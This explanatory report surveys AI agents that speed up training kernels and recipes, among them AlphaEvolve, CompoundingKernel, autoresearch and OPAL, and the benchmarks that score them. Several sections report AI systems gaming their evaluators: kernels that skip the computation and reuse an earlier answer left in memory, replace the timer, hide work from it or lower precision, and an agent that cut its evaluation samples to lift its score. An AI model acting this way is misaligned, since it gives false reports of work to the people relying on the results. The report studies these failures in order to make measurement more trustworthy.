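Setting the saved share to 0.01 gives *f* = 0.053, so the two published figures are consistent if the kernel took about 5% of Gemini's training time. Google hasn't published that share, and the estimate is rough. If the 1% was rounded from a value between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share is between about 3% and 8%. If "23% speedup" means that the running time fell by 23%, the central estimate drops to 4.3%.

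By the same formula, eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have cut the original training time by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve has already saved 1%, so further work on this kernel could save at most about another 4% of the original time. To cut training time by 10% with speedups of this size, engineers would need to find them in kernels that together account for more than half of the training time.

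A run that used to take 100 days now takes 99. If Google spends the extra day on more training, it has about 1% more compute to use.

### The saving in days of ordinary progress

For a sense of scale, the 1% can be compared with the general pace at which AI training becomes more efficient. Researchers measure this pace by how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. If it falls by a factor of *r* every year, then a 1% saving is worth

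365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln *r* days

At *r* = 3 this is 3.3 days, and at *r* = 6 it is 2.0 days.

The lower rate is the usual round figure from earlier work such as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Newer estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same ones. They found faster improvement in algorithmic efficiency than earlier studies had, though they consider the results broadly consistent with those studies. Sixfold a year, double the lower rate, is a reasonable value for a faster pace, and using it changes the answer by little more than a day.

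A constant yearly rate is a simplification. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared the pace before and after several cutoff years from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but its method could have missed a smaller one. Comparing the tiling heuristic with algorithmic progress also mixes two kinds of gain. Estimates of algorithmic progress normally count the arithmetic operations that training requires. The tiling heuristic leaves that number unchanged but lets the chips perform the operations faster, so its two or three days are in addition to ordinary algorithmic progress.

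The saving in engineers' time may matter more. According to Novikov and colleagues, optimizing the kernel used to take several months of dedicated work and now takes days of automated experiments. A team that can do this in days can repeat it for other kernels and for each new chip, and the 1% doesn't include the time saved or any further speedups.

### Details that are easy to get wrong

Google DeepMind's blog announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the work took weeks before automation, while the white paper says months. Both came out in the same week of May 2025, and neither explains the difference. Either figure supports the claim that automation saved a good deal of expert time, but the two are too far apart for a precise estimate.

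Google also reports a 32% speedup for FlashAttention, a common way of computing the attention operation in transformers. The speedup was for one configuration of a transformer that runs on GPUs for inference, which means using a finished model, and not for training Gemini. The blog gives the figure as up to 32.5%, under a heading that mentions both training and inference. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had generated, and an edit could have made the results wrong, so the team compared every candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

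In a third result, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. The white paper, unlike Google DeepMind's blog post, adds that software later in the design process independently found the same improvement. The chip would presumably have had the benefit anyway, a little later.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. This discovery is separate from the faster matrix multiplication in Gemini, which came from a tiling heuristic that did not change the kernel's mathematics.

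All the figures for Gemini are Google's own, and no outsider can time the kernel inside a Gemini training run. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Ernest Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, called the practical gains impressive but said that Google had given too little information to evaluate them, and that he lacked the expertise to do so reliably in any case. He asked the team to publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve had failed to improve on known solutions, the human time and computing that each result had taken, and the number of attempts with different settings. He also pointed out that a system with so many settings may need a lot of skill to use, so its developers' results may be a poor guide to how well it works for anyone else.

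For the Gemini kernel, the lack of a figure for the compute used in the search is probably not a serious gap. A few days of timing runs must use little compute compared with 1% of what it takes to train a leading model. The lack of information about failed attempts is a bigger problem. If the team tried 20 kernels and improved one, a typical search yields far less than the published case suggests.

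Davis also thought that the word "scientific" in the paper's title should have been "mathematical", and that press descriptions of the system as general-purpose were the opposite of the truth, because it can handle only problems with an automatic test. He is right about that limit, but it matters less for AI training, where running time and loss are both easy to measure. Google Cloud now sells AlphaEvolve, so outsiders can try the method themselves. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview, and the product became generally available in July 2026.

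### The AI CUDA Engineer and its false speedups

The tiling search was safe because candidates could change very little. A search that writes whole kernels can find larger gains, but its evaluator also has to check that each kernel performs the required computation.

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The company claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a library many researchers use to write their models. Within days, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the kernels were bogus. A user of the social network X had examined them and found that the system was cheating the evaluation.

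The evaluator was meant to run a trusted version of each operation, run the new kernel and compare the outputs. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, attribute the false result to reused memory. The trusted version leaves its correct answer in the GPU's memory. If the new kernel is then given the same memory for its output, it can do nothing, which makes it extremely fast, and the evaluator will read the old answer and accept it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark KernelBench, lists this among the common tricks in generated kernels. Another is to write a new kernel but never call it, and use an existing library function instead.

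*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes a statement in which Sakana acknowledged that the exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases and that the system had found other loopholes. The company apologized, made the evaluator stricter and promised to revise the paper.

This can happen even to a company that is not unusually careless. A kernel that skips the computation runs faster than any kernel that does it, so once one such candidate passes the evaluator, the search uses it as a parent and spreads the trick. A better search will find gaps in the evaluator sooner. The problem also went beyond one company. Qu and colleagues cite a stricter re-evaluation of KernelBench in which the best model's speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than the PyTorch code they were supposed to improve.

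### Measuring kernels against the limits of the hardware

A speedup also depends on how slow the starting point was. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a benchmark from NVIDIA that compares kernels with the limits of the chip instead. It has 235 problems from 124 AI models, all for the company's B200 GPU. For each problem, software estimates the shortest time the hardware could possibly need, which the benchmark's creators call the speed of light:

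*T*(limit) = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

A kernel that takes time *T* then receives the score

*S* = (*T*(baseline) − *T*(limit)) / [(*T* − *T*(limit)) + (*T*(baseline) − *T*(limit))]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50 / (25 + 50), or 0.67. The limit also helps expose cheating. When a kernel appears to beat the limit, NVIDIA's team checks both the kernel and their own estimate of the limit.

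Lin and colleagues found that speedup alone was a poor guide to how much faster a solution could still get. A solution could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware limit. Their own agents reached a median score of 0.732 when ordinary PyTorch code was the baseline. They also rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the problem called for. Other submissions replaced the function that measured the time, or hid work where the timer didn't measure it.

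The best valid solutions from these agents then became the baseline that later entrants have to beat, so scores on the public leaderboards are not comparable with the 0.732.

### What limits kernel agents in 2026

As of November 11, 2026, CompoundingKernel, a system from Amazon, led three of the benchmark's four boards. On the 209 problems of those boards, its kernels ran 4.4 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline on average. This is far above AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup, but the tasks were very different. NVIDIA's baseline uses only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and CompoundingKernel could rewrite all of it. AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes in a kernel that Google's experts had already tuned.

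CompoundingKernel works much like AlphaEvolve, with an archive of earlier kernels and a language model that edits them. A second model, the controller, reads the archive, chooses a parent kernel and gives each editing agent instructions on what to try. Every agent is Claude Opus 5.5, with no further training for the task. Checks outside the model determine whether a kernel is correct.

The archive keeps correct kernels even when they are slow. *KernelArc* (2026) describes a rival system with a stricter rule: a change replaces the current best only if the evaluator confirms that it is correct and faster, though agents can work for a while from versions that are nearly as good. On one of Amazon's problems, the search had reached 9.71 times the baseline speed when the controller started a rewrite of the attention part, and the first attempt ran at only 1.52 times. Two attempts later the search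 reached 13.97, and eventually 27.36. The best kernel that didn't descend from the slow one reached 24.87, so continuing from the slow kernel made the final result about 10% faster.

Amazon's team ran more than a thousand agents at once and concluded that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits such a search. Early in the run, agents had reserved every GPU and about five requests were waiting for each one, but the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time because agents held them while other processors compiled code and while a command shell took 12 to 15 seconds to start. After the team moved the compiling elsewhere, shortened the shell's start time and made a few other changes, the number of kernels tested per hour rose by a factor of 3.6 on the same GPUs.

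A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Qu and colleagues compared their controller with a fixed formula for choosing parents. Given equal time, the controller did better on 35 of 38 problems and made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. Given equal numbers of attempts, it did better on only 15. The controller therefore did better because it tested more kernels, not because it chose better parents. The conclusion is plausible but not established, because the team hasn't run the direct test, which is to vary only the number of agents.

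If it holds, adding more or cheaper agents will speed up discovery only where tests are also fast and reliable. Kernels are close to the ideal case, because building and timing one takes seconds or minutes. Returns still fell quickly in Amazon's run, where the first 15% of the run produced 73% to 85% of the total rise in score on each board.

These results are also weaker evidence about training than readers of the leaderboards might think, because only 46 of the benchmark's 235 problems involve the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients. The rest are forward passes, which finished models also need. Plain matrix multiplication, the operation that AlphaEvolve sped up for Gemini, is among the areas where CompoundingKernel remains furthest from the hardware limit. Qu and colleagues plan to put their kernels into software that serves complete models, but they expect a smaller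 gain there than on single kernels because such software already uses tuned libraries.

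## How research agents rewrite whole training recipes

The search for a better tiling rule could change only a small piece of one kernel's code. In 2026, researchers began giving language-model agents the whole training script, so that one search could vary the architecture, optimizer, schedule and batch size. The best-known such system is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released in March. It scores every change by the loss on held-out text, so it is a capability-directed search, like the ones that produced Lion and the Gemini tiling rule.

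### The keep-or-revert loop

Karpathy, quoted in *karpathy/autoresearch*, describes giving an AI agent a small but real training setup and letting it experiment overnight. The agent works in a repeating four-step loop.

1. It edits `train.py`, the file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop.

2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.

3. It measures the loss on validation text, which the model hasn't trained on.

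4. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

The agent can't change the data loading, install new software or touch the evaluation code, according to techntrek (2026). Each training run lasts five minutes, not counting startup and compilation, and the agent gets through about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

Every experiment trains for the same five minutes, so the agent can compare results even when it changes the size of the model. A larger model usually learns more from each batch but processes fewer batches in that time, so the agent keeps it only if the extra learning per batch outweighs the smaller number of batches. The winning recipe is therefore the best one found for five-minute runs on that particular GPU, and a longer run or a faster chip might favor a different one.

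The loss needs a similar adjustment. If the agent changes how the software cuts text into tokens, the loss per token changes too, because longer tokens are harder to predict but there are fewer of them. Autoresearch therefore uses bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss on the validation text / (ln 2 × number of bytes in that text)

Lower scores are better. If a model's loss averages 3.0 per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, its score is 3.0 / (0.693 × 4.5), or 0.96.

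Autoresearch keeps only one current version, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps a database of many earlier programs. Keeping one version makes autoresearch simple to run, but it can't pass through a worse version to reach a better one unless the agent makes both changes at once. Amazon's kernel search reached its fastest version of one kernel by continuing from a slow rewrite that a keep-or-revert loop would have thrown away.

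### What autoresearch found

Karpathy let the agent work for about two days on nanochat, his open-source project for training a small chat model cheaply. It tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Karpathy then applied them all to a 24-layer model, which cut the training time it needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fortune (2026) calls this an 11% speedup and notes that the larger model was still fairly small.

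An 11% cut spread evenly over 20 changes comes to about 0.6% each. With effects this small, the loop probably kept a few useless changes because of lucky runs. The result on the larger model shows only that the changes helped as a set.

Two of the changes corrected oversights named in The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). One was a missing scaler in attention, the operation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. A scaler multiplies the scores that set these amounts, and a larger one concentrates attention on fewer tokens. The other was a lack of regularization on the value embeddings, extra tables of learned numbers that feed into attention. Karpathy had spent months tuning this setup by hand, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*,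 so it's notable that the agent found anything. But both fixes are standard techniques that he would presumably have applied himself if he had noticed the gaps.

Training GPT-2 took 168 hours and cost about $43,000 in 2019, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. Faster chips and human engineering had already made it about 900 times cheaper before the agent started, with nanochat bringing the cost down to $48. The agent's 11% improvement saved roughly another $5 per run.

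In another run, on eight H100 GPUs, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, according to Garry's List. That is about one in ten, compared with one in 35 in the two-day run. In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible. The time to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. This time the agent also wrote new architecture code, including a "smear gate", which mixes a little of the previous token's representation into each token. However, Karpathy had directed it to a contest where people had already tried many ideas.

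Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective metric exists. He expects less progress elsewhere, and told an interviewer that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse". If he is right, these loops are better at lowering a loss than at explaining why the loss fell.

### Two attempts to improve Muon

Autoresearch can change anything in the training file. Two other projects from 2026 focused on the optimizer, and both ended up modifying Muon, which people designed in 2024 for a network's weight matrices.

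Muon first adds recent gradients together into a momentum matrix *M*. Any matrix can be written as

*M* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* contain directions and Σ lists how strongly *M* acts along each of them. Muon approximately replaces every strength with 1 and uses *U V*ᵀ as the update. If *M* has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, plain momentum would take a step 100 times longer in the first, but Muon moves equally far in both. This operation, called orthogonalization, needs only one stored value per weight, while AdamW needs two.

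Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, asked an agent whether a second stored value could improve Muon. In each full test, the agent trained a 124-million-parameter language model for 10,000 steps. It ran more than 40 experiments over more than 20 hours without human help, under instructions to change only one thing at a time.

Two changes worked. Normalizing the momentum before orthogonalization lowered validation perplexity by about 3%, and adding weight decay lowered it by about 2%. Together they gave a perplexity about 5% lower than Muon's, and about 8% lower than AdamW's. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a 5% reduction corresponds to a drop in loss of

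ln(1/0.95) = 0.051

For a model whose loss is around 3, that is under 2%. The team reproduced the result with other random seeds and settings, so it is better supported than most findings from research agents. The agent also found a version that needed no extra memory and still improved perplexity by about 4.8%, so the spare memory that prompted the original question made almost no difference.

Neither change was clearly new. Weight decay is a standard technique that the codebase had left out of its version of Muon. The agent searched the literature and found three independent papers describing different ways to normalize Muon's updates. Zimmer and colleagues do not claim novelty, and they note that they tested only one architecture and one dataset.

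The team based the agent's working rules on failures it had seen in earlier projects. One agent had reduced the number of evaluation samples to save time, which also happened to improve its score. Another ran out of memory and concluded that the method didn't scale, when the cause was a large matrix that the code didn't need to create. In a third case, more relevant to spillover, the team had asked an agent to repair a faulty method for pruning, which means deleting weights from a finished model. While investigating the failure, the agent found a different, more effective technique that adjusts the remaining weights. Its evaluator still rewarded low perplexity, but the case shows that an agent's most useful finding may not be the one its user asked for.

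*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricts its agents much more tightly. They write optimizers in a small typed language, in which every quantity has a declared kind, such as a single number or a matrix. The language's building blocks include momentum, signs, row normalization and Muon's orthogonalization. Before training starts, a compiler rejects programs that combine these wrongly, for instance by applying a matrix operation to a single number.

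The system has four roles: a Theorist proposes a hypothesis, a Designer turns it into several programs, an Engineer compiles and tests them, and a Reviewer scores the results. If the search keeps failing because the language can't express an idea, the Reviewer can approve a small addition to the language. Each candidate starts from a stated hypothesis, whereas the Lion search mutated programs without one. A candidate's score still depends mostly on how well it trains a model.

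The best result, RS-MR, changes Muon in three ways. It scales the rows of the momentum matrix to the same size before orthogonalization, which is close to what Zimmer's agent did. It shortens the step slightly when momentum is large. It also divides the matrix into blocks and multiplies each block's update by two gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that are high when the update agrees with the gradient. One gate reflects past agreement and the other current agreement. The current-agreement gate is 0.5 when the cosine between the block's update and its gradient is 0, 0.73 when it is 0.15, and 0.27 when it is −0.15.

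Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on a nanochat model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 3.15 billion tokens. RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte, a 0.57% improvement over Muon's 0.8029. It was ahead at every checkpoint, so its lead was not a fluke at the last step, but it could still be due to a lucky random seed. AdamW reached 0.8984, so switching from AdamW to Muon, a human invention, reduced bits per byte about 20 times as much as switching from Muon to RS-MR.

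Lion finished at 0.9201, behind AdamW. This contradicts the Lion paper's results less directly than it seems to, because Lion needs a much lower learning rate than AdamW, and a ranking like this depends on how carefully each optimizer was tuned.

### How much depends on the model and on luck

Running the same system with different language models shows how much of the gain comes from the model. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this at Morgan Stanley in *ALPHALAB*. Their system had 50 experiments to find the best recipe for designing and training a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

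AlphaLab has more structure than autoresearch. One agent first studies the data and searches for earlier work. Others build the evaluator and check it for errors. A Strategist then proposes experiments and Workers run them. The system records what it has learned in a shared playbook for later experiments.

| System | Language model | Best bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaLab | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.758 |
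| AlphaLab | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.869 |
| AlphaLab | GPT-5.2 | 0.970 |
| Keep-or-revert loop | GPT-5.2 | 1.020 |
| One attempt and one retry | GPT-5.2 | 1.248 |

GPT-5.1-mini is missing because it never converted its loss to bits per byte correctly. It ran 33 experiments with meaningless scores and diagnosed the error only after using up its budget.

Hogan and colleagues also ran the experimental phase five times with GPT-5.2 and identical inputs. The runs' best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, a spread of 0.056. The worst run only matched the simple keep-or-revert loop, so the advantage of the more elaborate system is uncertain. Removing the playbook worsened the score by 0.024, which is about one standard deviation between repeated runs and could be noise. Leaving out the initial study of the data worsened it by 0.121, which is harder to attribute to noise.

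Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 0.212, almost four times the whole spread. One Opus campaign isn't enough to measure the gap precisely, but the better model very probably did better research here. Part of the difference came from ordinary programming, as 38% of GPT-5.2's experiments failed, mainly because PyTorch had changed. Opus also settled on a network shape better suited to such a small model.

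### Changing the optimizer while the model trains

All of these systems finish one training run before deciding what to try in the next. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) presents OPAL, which works inside a single run. It is meant for someone who has a new dataset or architecture and can train only once.

The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, controls two programs. The first, `analysis.py`, takes whatever measurements of the training the agent chooses, such as the size of the gradients in each part of the network. The second, `updater.py`, is the optimizer. At intervals the agent reads the measurements, decides whether to rewrite either program, and explains its decision. Training can continue while the agent decides, with any new code taking effect a little later. Runs that continued this way took 1 to 14% longer than runs without an agent, while runs that stopped for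 every decision took 1.3 to 4.4 times as long. One image-generation run needed about 100 decisions, which cost $6.42 in model fees on top of about $510 of GPU time.

Some of the edits resemble the work of a careful engineer. In one run, the agent noticed that the values in the token embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, had magnitudes of about 15. At that size, the 16-bit format that stored them can represent only values 0.0625 apart, so ordinary rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.03. As the learning rate fell, the table would have learned less and less. The agent switched to a more careful way of rounding for this table only. In another run, it compared two learning rates by alternating between them every few hundred steps and measuring how fast the loss fell under each.

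The agent also learned to filter out bad data. The team inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training of a small image classifier without telling the agent. The first two stretches reduced accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points, about as much as with ordinary optimizers. The agent then wrote a filter that holds back batches with an unusually high loss. After some tuning, accuracy fell by 12 points in the third stretch and not at all in the fourth, while the baselines with protection against large gradients lost 28 to 76 points each time.

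OPAL did better in most of the larger comparisons. On one image-generation task, it achieved an FID of 1.83 (lower is better), compared with 2.18 for the official recipe. But Bai and colleagues report running most experiments only once and a few three times. They also measured complete runs without isolating the effect of each edit, so the agent's stated reasons for an edit are not evidence that the edit helped.

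The quality of the baseline matters at least as much. For a small language model in Amharic, the official recipe scored 83.48 bits per sentence, and OPAL lowered this to 81.11. Bai and colleagues then tried several fixed learning rates without any agent, and the best, twenty times the official value, reached 80.89. OPAL had achieved about nine tenths of that improvement in a single run, which is useful to someone who can't test several learning rates. When OPAL started from the improved recipe, it reached 80.73, only 0.16 better. The gains were also smaller on modded-nanogpt, where many people had already tuned the recipe.

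At about the same time, Lu, Sun and Lin (2026) tested how much the later decisions contribute. In *RSI-Opt*, they used a similar agent but gave it instructions and code that a second agent had improved over several generations of runs. On the three tasks used for this improvement, the agent's first decisions produced most of the gain, so it was apparently choosing a good recipe at the start more than reacting to events. Later decisions helped more on unfamiliar tasks. Results on other machine-learning tasks peaked early and then worsened as the instructions kept adapting to the three training tasks, a pattern much like the meta-overfitting in the Lion search.

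### A 52-fold speedup of a small script

In a related test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop* gives these figures in its account of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human needs 4 to 8 hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

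This is a large improvement in less than a year on work that engineers at AI companies do. But it doesn't mean that Claude can train a leading model 52 times faster, or even twice as fast.

The speedups are so large mainly because the starting script is inefficient. Speedups multiply, so fixing several ordinary faults can make a script many times faster. In an invented example, a script runs 8 times slower than necessary because it processes examples one at a time instead of together. It loses another factor of 2 by using 32-bit numbers where 16 bits would do, and a factor of 3.25 by reading its data from disk at every step. Fixing all three makes it 8 × 2 × 3.25 = 52 times faster. Any team that trains a leading model removed such faults long ago.

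The hardware also limits how much faster a run can get. If a large run already uses 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic speed, no rewrite that performs the same arithmetic on the same chips can make it more than 2.5 times faster. A small, unoptimized script may use less than 1%, which leaves room for a 100-fold speedup. Large runs also spend time on problems that a small script doesn't have, such as moving data between thousands of chips and recovering when one fails. An agent can't test a fix for those problems in a few minutes on one machine.

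In the published cases, AI systems made smaller improvements to code that people had already worked on more. Claude sped up an unoptimized script 52-fold, autoresearch cut 11% from the training time of a small model that Karpathy had tuned for months, and AlphaEvolve cut 1% from Gemini's training time. The tasks and systems differ, so these results don't establish a trend, but they are a reason to ask how optimized the baseline was before comparing speedups.

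### Retuned settings, known techniques and new methods

The changes that these agents made fall into three groups, though some could go in more than one.

| Kind of change | Examples | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retuned settings | Attention scaler in nanochat | Part of the 11% cut in training time |
| | Learning rates in OPAL's runs | Not measured separately |
| | Depth and width of the network in AlphaLab | Not measured separately |
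| Known techniques recombined | Weight decay added to Muon | About 2% lower perplexity |
| | Regularization of nanochat's value embeddings | Part of the 11% cut |
| | Smear gate in nanochat | Part of the cut from 1.80 to 1.65 hours |
| | OPAL's switch from AdamW to Muon | Not measured separately |
| Possibly new methods | RS-MR | 0.57% fewer bits per byte than Muon |
| | Normalization before orthogonalization | About 3% lower perplexity, with close parallels in other papers |

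The evidence is mostly of the first two kinds. Changing settings alone can help a lot. In the Amharic experiment, a better learning rate helped slightly more than everything OPAL did in its first run. Adding known techniques helped wherever someone had left them out. RS-MR has the best claim to be a new method, but its parts are familiar. Li and colleagues describe it as a Muon-like update with row normalization and a gate in the style of MAGMA, an existing method. Bai and colleagues also cite precedents for how OPAL's agent limited gradient spikes in individual parts of a network.

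Most human papers on optimizers also recombine existing parts, as does Lion, so recombination alone doesn't show that agents can't invent anything. The results also depend on how the search is designed. A new method often needs its own learning rate and other settings before it works well, while the current recipe's settings already suit it. A loop that tests each idea for five minutes will usually reject the new method and keep a small adjustment to the old one, even when the new method would have performed better after another day of tuning.

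## What machine-learning engineering benchmarks measure

Autoresearch, AlphaLab and OPAL each chose their own starting recipe, and their gains depended a good deal on how well tuned that recipe already was. A benchmark gives every agent the same task, budget and scoring rule, which makes results easier to compare. The benchmarks that come closest to measuring whether agents can improve AI training are MLE-bench, RE-Bench, the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark and PostTrainBench.

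### Kaggle competitions and research engineering

MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent receives a competition's description and training data, and must submit predictions for examples whose answers it hasn't seen. Software compares the agent's score with the human scores on the original leaderboard to work out where it would have placed, then awards medals by Kaggle's rules. In a contest with 2,000 teams, 200th place is enough for a bronze medal and 14th for a gold.

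In OpenAI's first tests, the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of the Kaggle competitions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that reached 47%. These medal rates are only a rough comparison with people, since many Kaggle entrants are hobbyists and a recent agent can build on pretrained models that didn't exist when the older contests took place.

OpenAI has since revised the benchmark. Its system card for GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026, describes a version with 72 problems, in which competitions from 2025 and 2026 replace those that had become too easy or provided little information. OpenAI now uses extra computing to generate a set of strong solutions, then ranks each agent's ordinary solution by percentile within that set. A score therefore now compares AI systems with one another instead of with people. OpenAI considers this version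 closer to saturation than the original, but more informative.

RE-Bench, which the evaluation organization METR also published in 2024, has a stronger human baseline. Its seven tasks resemble the daily work of a research engineer, such as making a kernel faster or using small experiments to predict good settings for a larger training run. The agent receives a working but mediocre solution, GPUs and a scoring function that it can run as often as it likes. METR then normalizes the result:

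normalized score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The reference result comes from an expert's strong solution. If the starting solution scores 20, the reference 60 and the agent 50, the agent's normalized score is 0.75.

METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at RE-Bench tasks. With two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. METR later combined RE-Bench with other tasks into a larger suite, which it uses to estimate the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

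### Reproducing known speedups

The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) draws on modded-nanogpt, the public contest where Karpathy later told his agent to look for ideas. The agent receives the training script that set one record, sometimes with a hint about what the next record holder changed, and must write a faster script that reaches the same loss. Its score is the share of the human speedup that it recovers. If people cut the training time from 20 minutes to 15 and the agent cuts it to 18, the agent has recovered 40%. Rank and colleagues report that the best agents in the original study recovered 46% with hints.

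OpenAI now runs a related test in which the agent has one H100 GPU and tries to train a small model to a target score as fast as possible. The reward is

(*T*(baseline) − *T*(agent)) / *T*(baseline)

The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it cuts training time by that percentage. With a hypothetical baseline of 60 minutes, it would train in 16.6 minutes, or 3.6 times as fast. An agent that scored 60%, about 12 points lower, would need 24 minutes, which is 45% longer. As with Anthropic's training-script test, the score depends heavily on how slow the baseline was. OpenAI reports that two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on this task. It adds that success on such a small task doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate training runs at the scale of leading models.

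### Post-training a small model in ten hours

PostTrainBench gives the agent more freedom than the other three. Rank and colleagues provide a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target benchmark, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. The agent gets no starter code or data, and must submit a trained version of the model that does better on the target. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the evaluation software or submit a different model. Four base models and seven targets make 28 combinations. The human baseline is the official instruction-tuned versions of the models, which companies release after their own post-training.

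In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Gemma solved none of the test problems at the start. Claude's first training attempt used about 203,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, found that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. Gemma then solved 28.7% of the problems. A final attempt with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The model fees came to $4.62.

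| Agent or model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no examples in the prompt | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 9.9 |
| Base models, a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 led when the benchmark came out in March 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has the highest score in the table, from November. It is a system of several agents that plans with a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training process at a time. In eight months, agents went from closing 36% of the gap between the base and official models to closing 72%.

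These scores depend on both the model and the software it runs in, so a low score can mean that the model lacked good tools. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, and 39.0 in TrainExplorer. In the original study, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's tool and 7.7 in an open-source one, which is barely above the score without any training.

### How a PostTrainBench score adds up

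The overall score is a weighted average. For each target, Rank and colleagues measure the gap between the official and base models and make the weight proportional to 1 divided by that gap. Closing the whole gap on any target then adds the same amount, whether the gap is 27 points wide or 83. The seven gaps together are worth 51.14 − 7.53 = 43.61 points, so each is worth 6.23:

score = 7.53 + 6.23 × (sum of the shares of the seven gaps that the agent closed)

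The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over the four base models, work out as follows.

| Target | Base | Sol's models | Official | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 7.5 | 29.2 | 0.21 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 26.4 | 70.2 | 0.36 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 94.4 | 85.0 | 1.11 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 | 0.78 |
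| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 69.5 | 87.0 | 0.74 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 27.4 | 43.3 | 0.53 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 0.87 |

The shares add up to 4.60, and 7.53 + 6.23 × 4.60 is 36.2. The single score does not show that Sol's models beat the official ones at calling functions but remained far behind them in competition mathematics.

Some of the points are also much easier to earn than others. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. The base models score 8.5% because they often fail to give an answer in the required form. If an agent only taught a model to name one of the options, and the model guessed at random, the agent would close 60% of the GPQA gap and gain 3.7 points.

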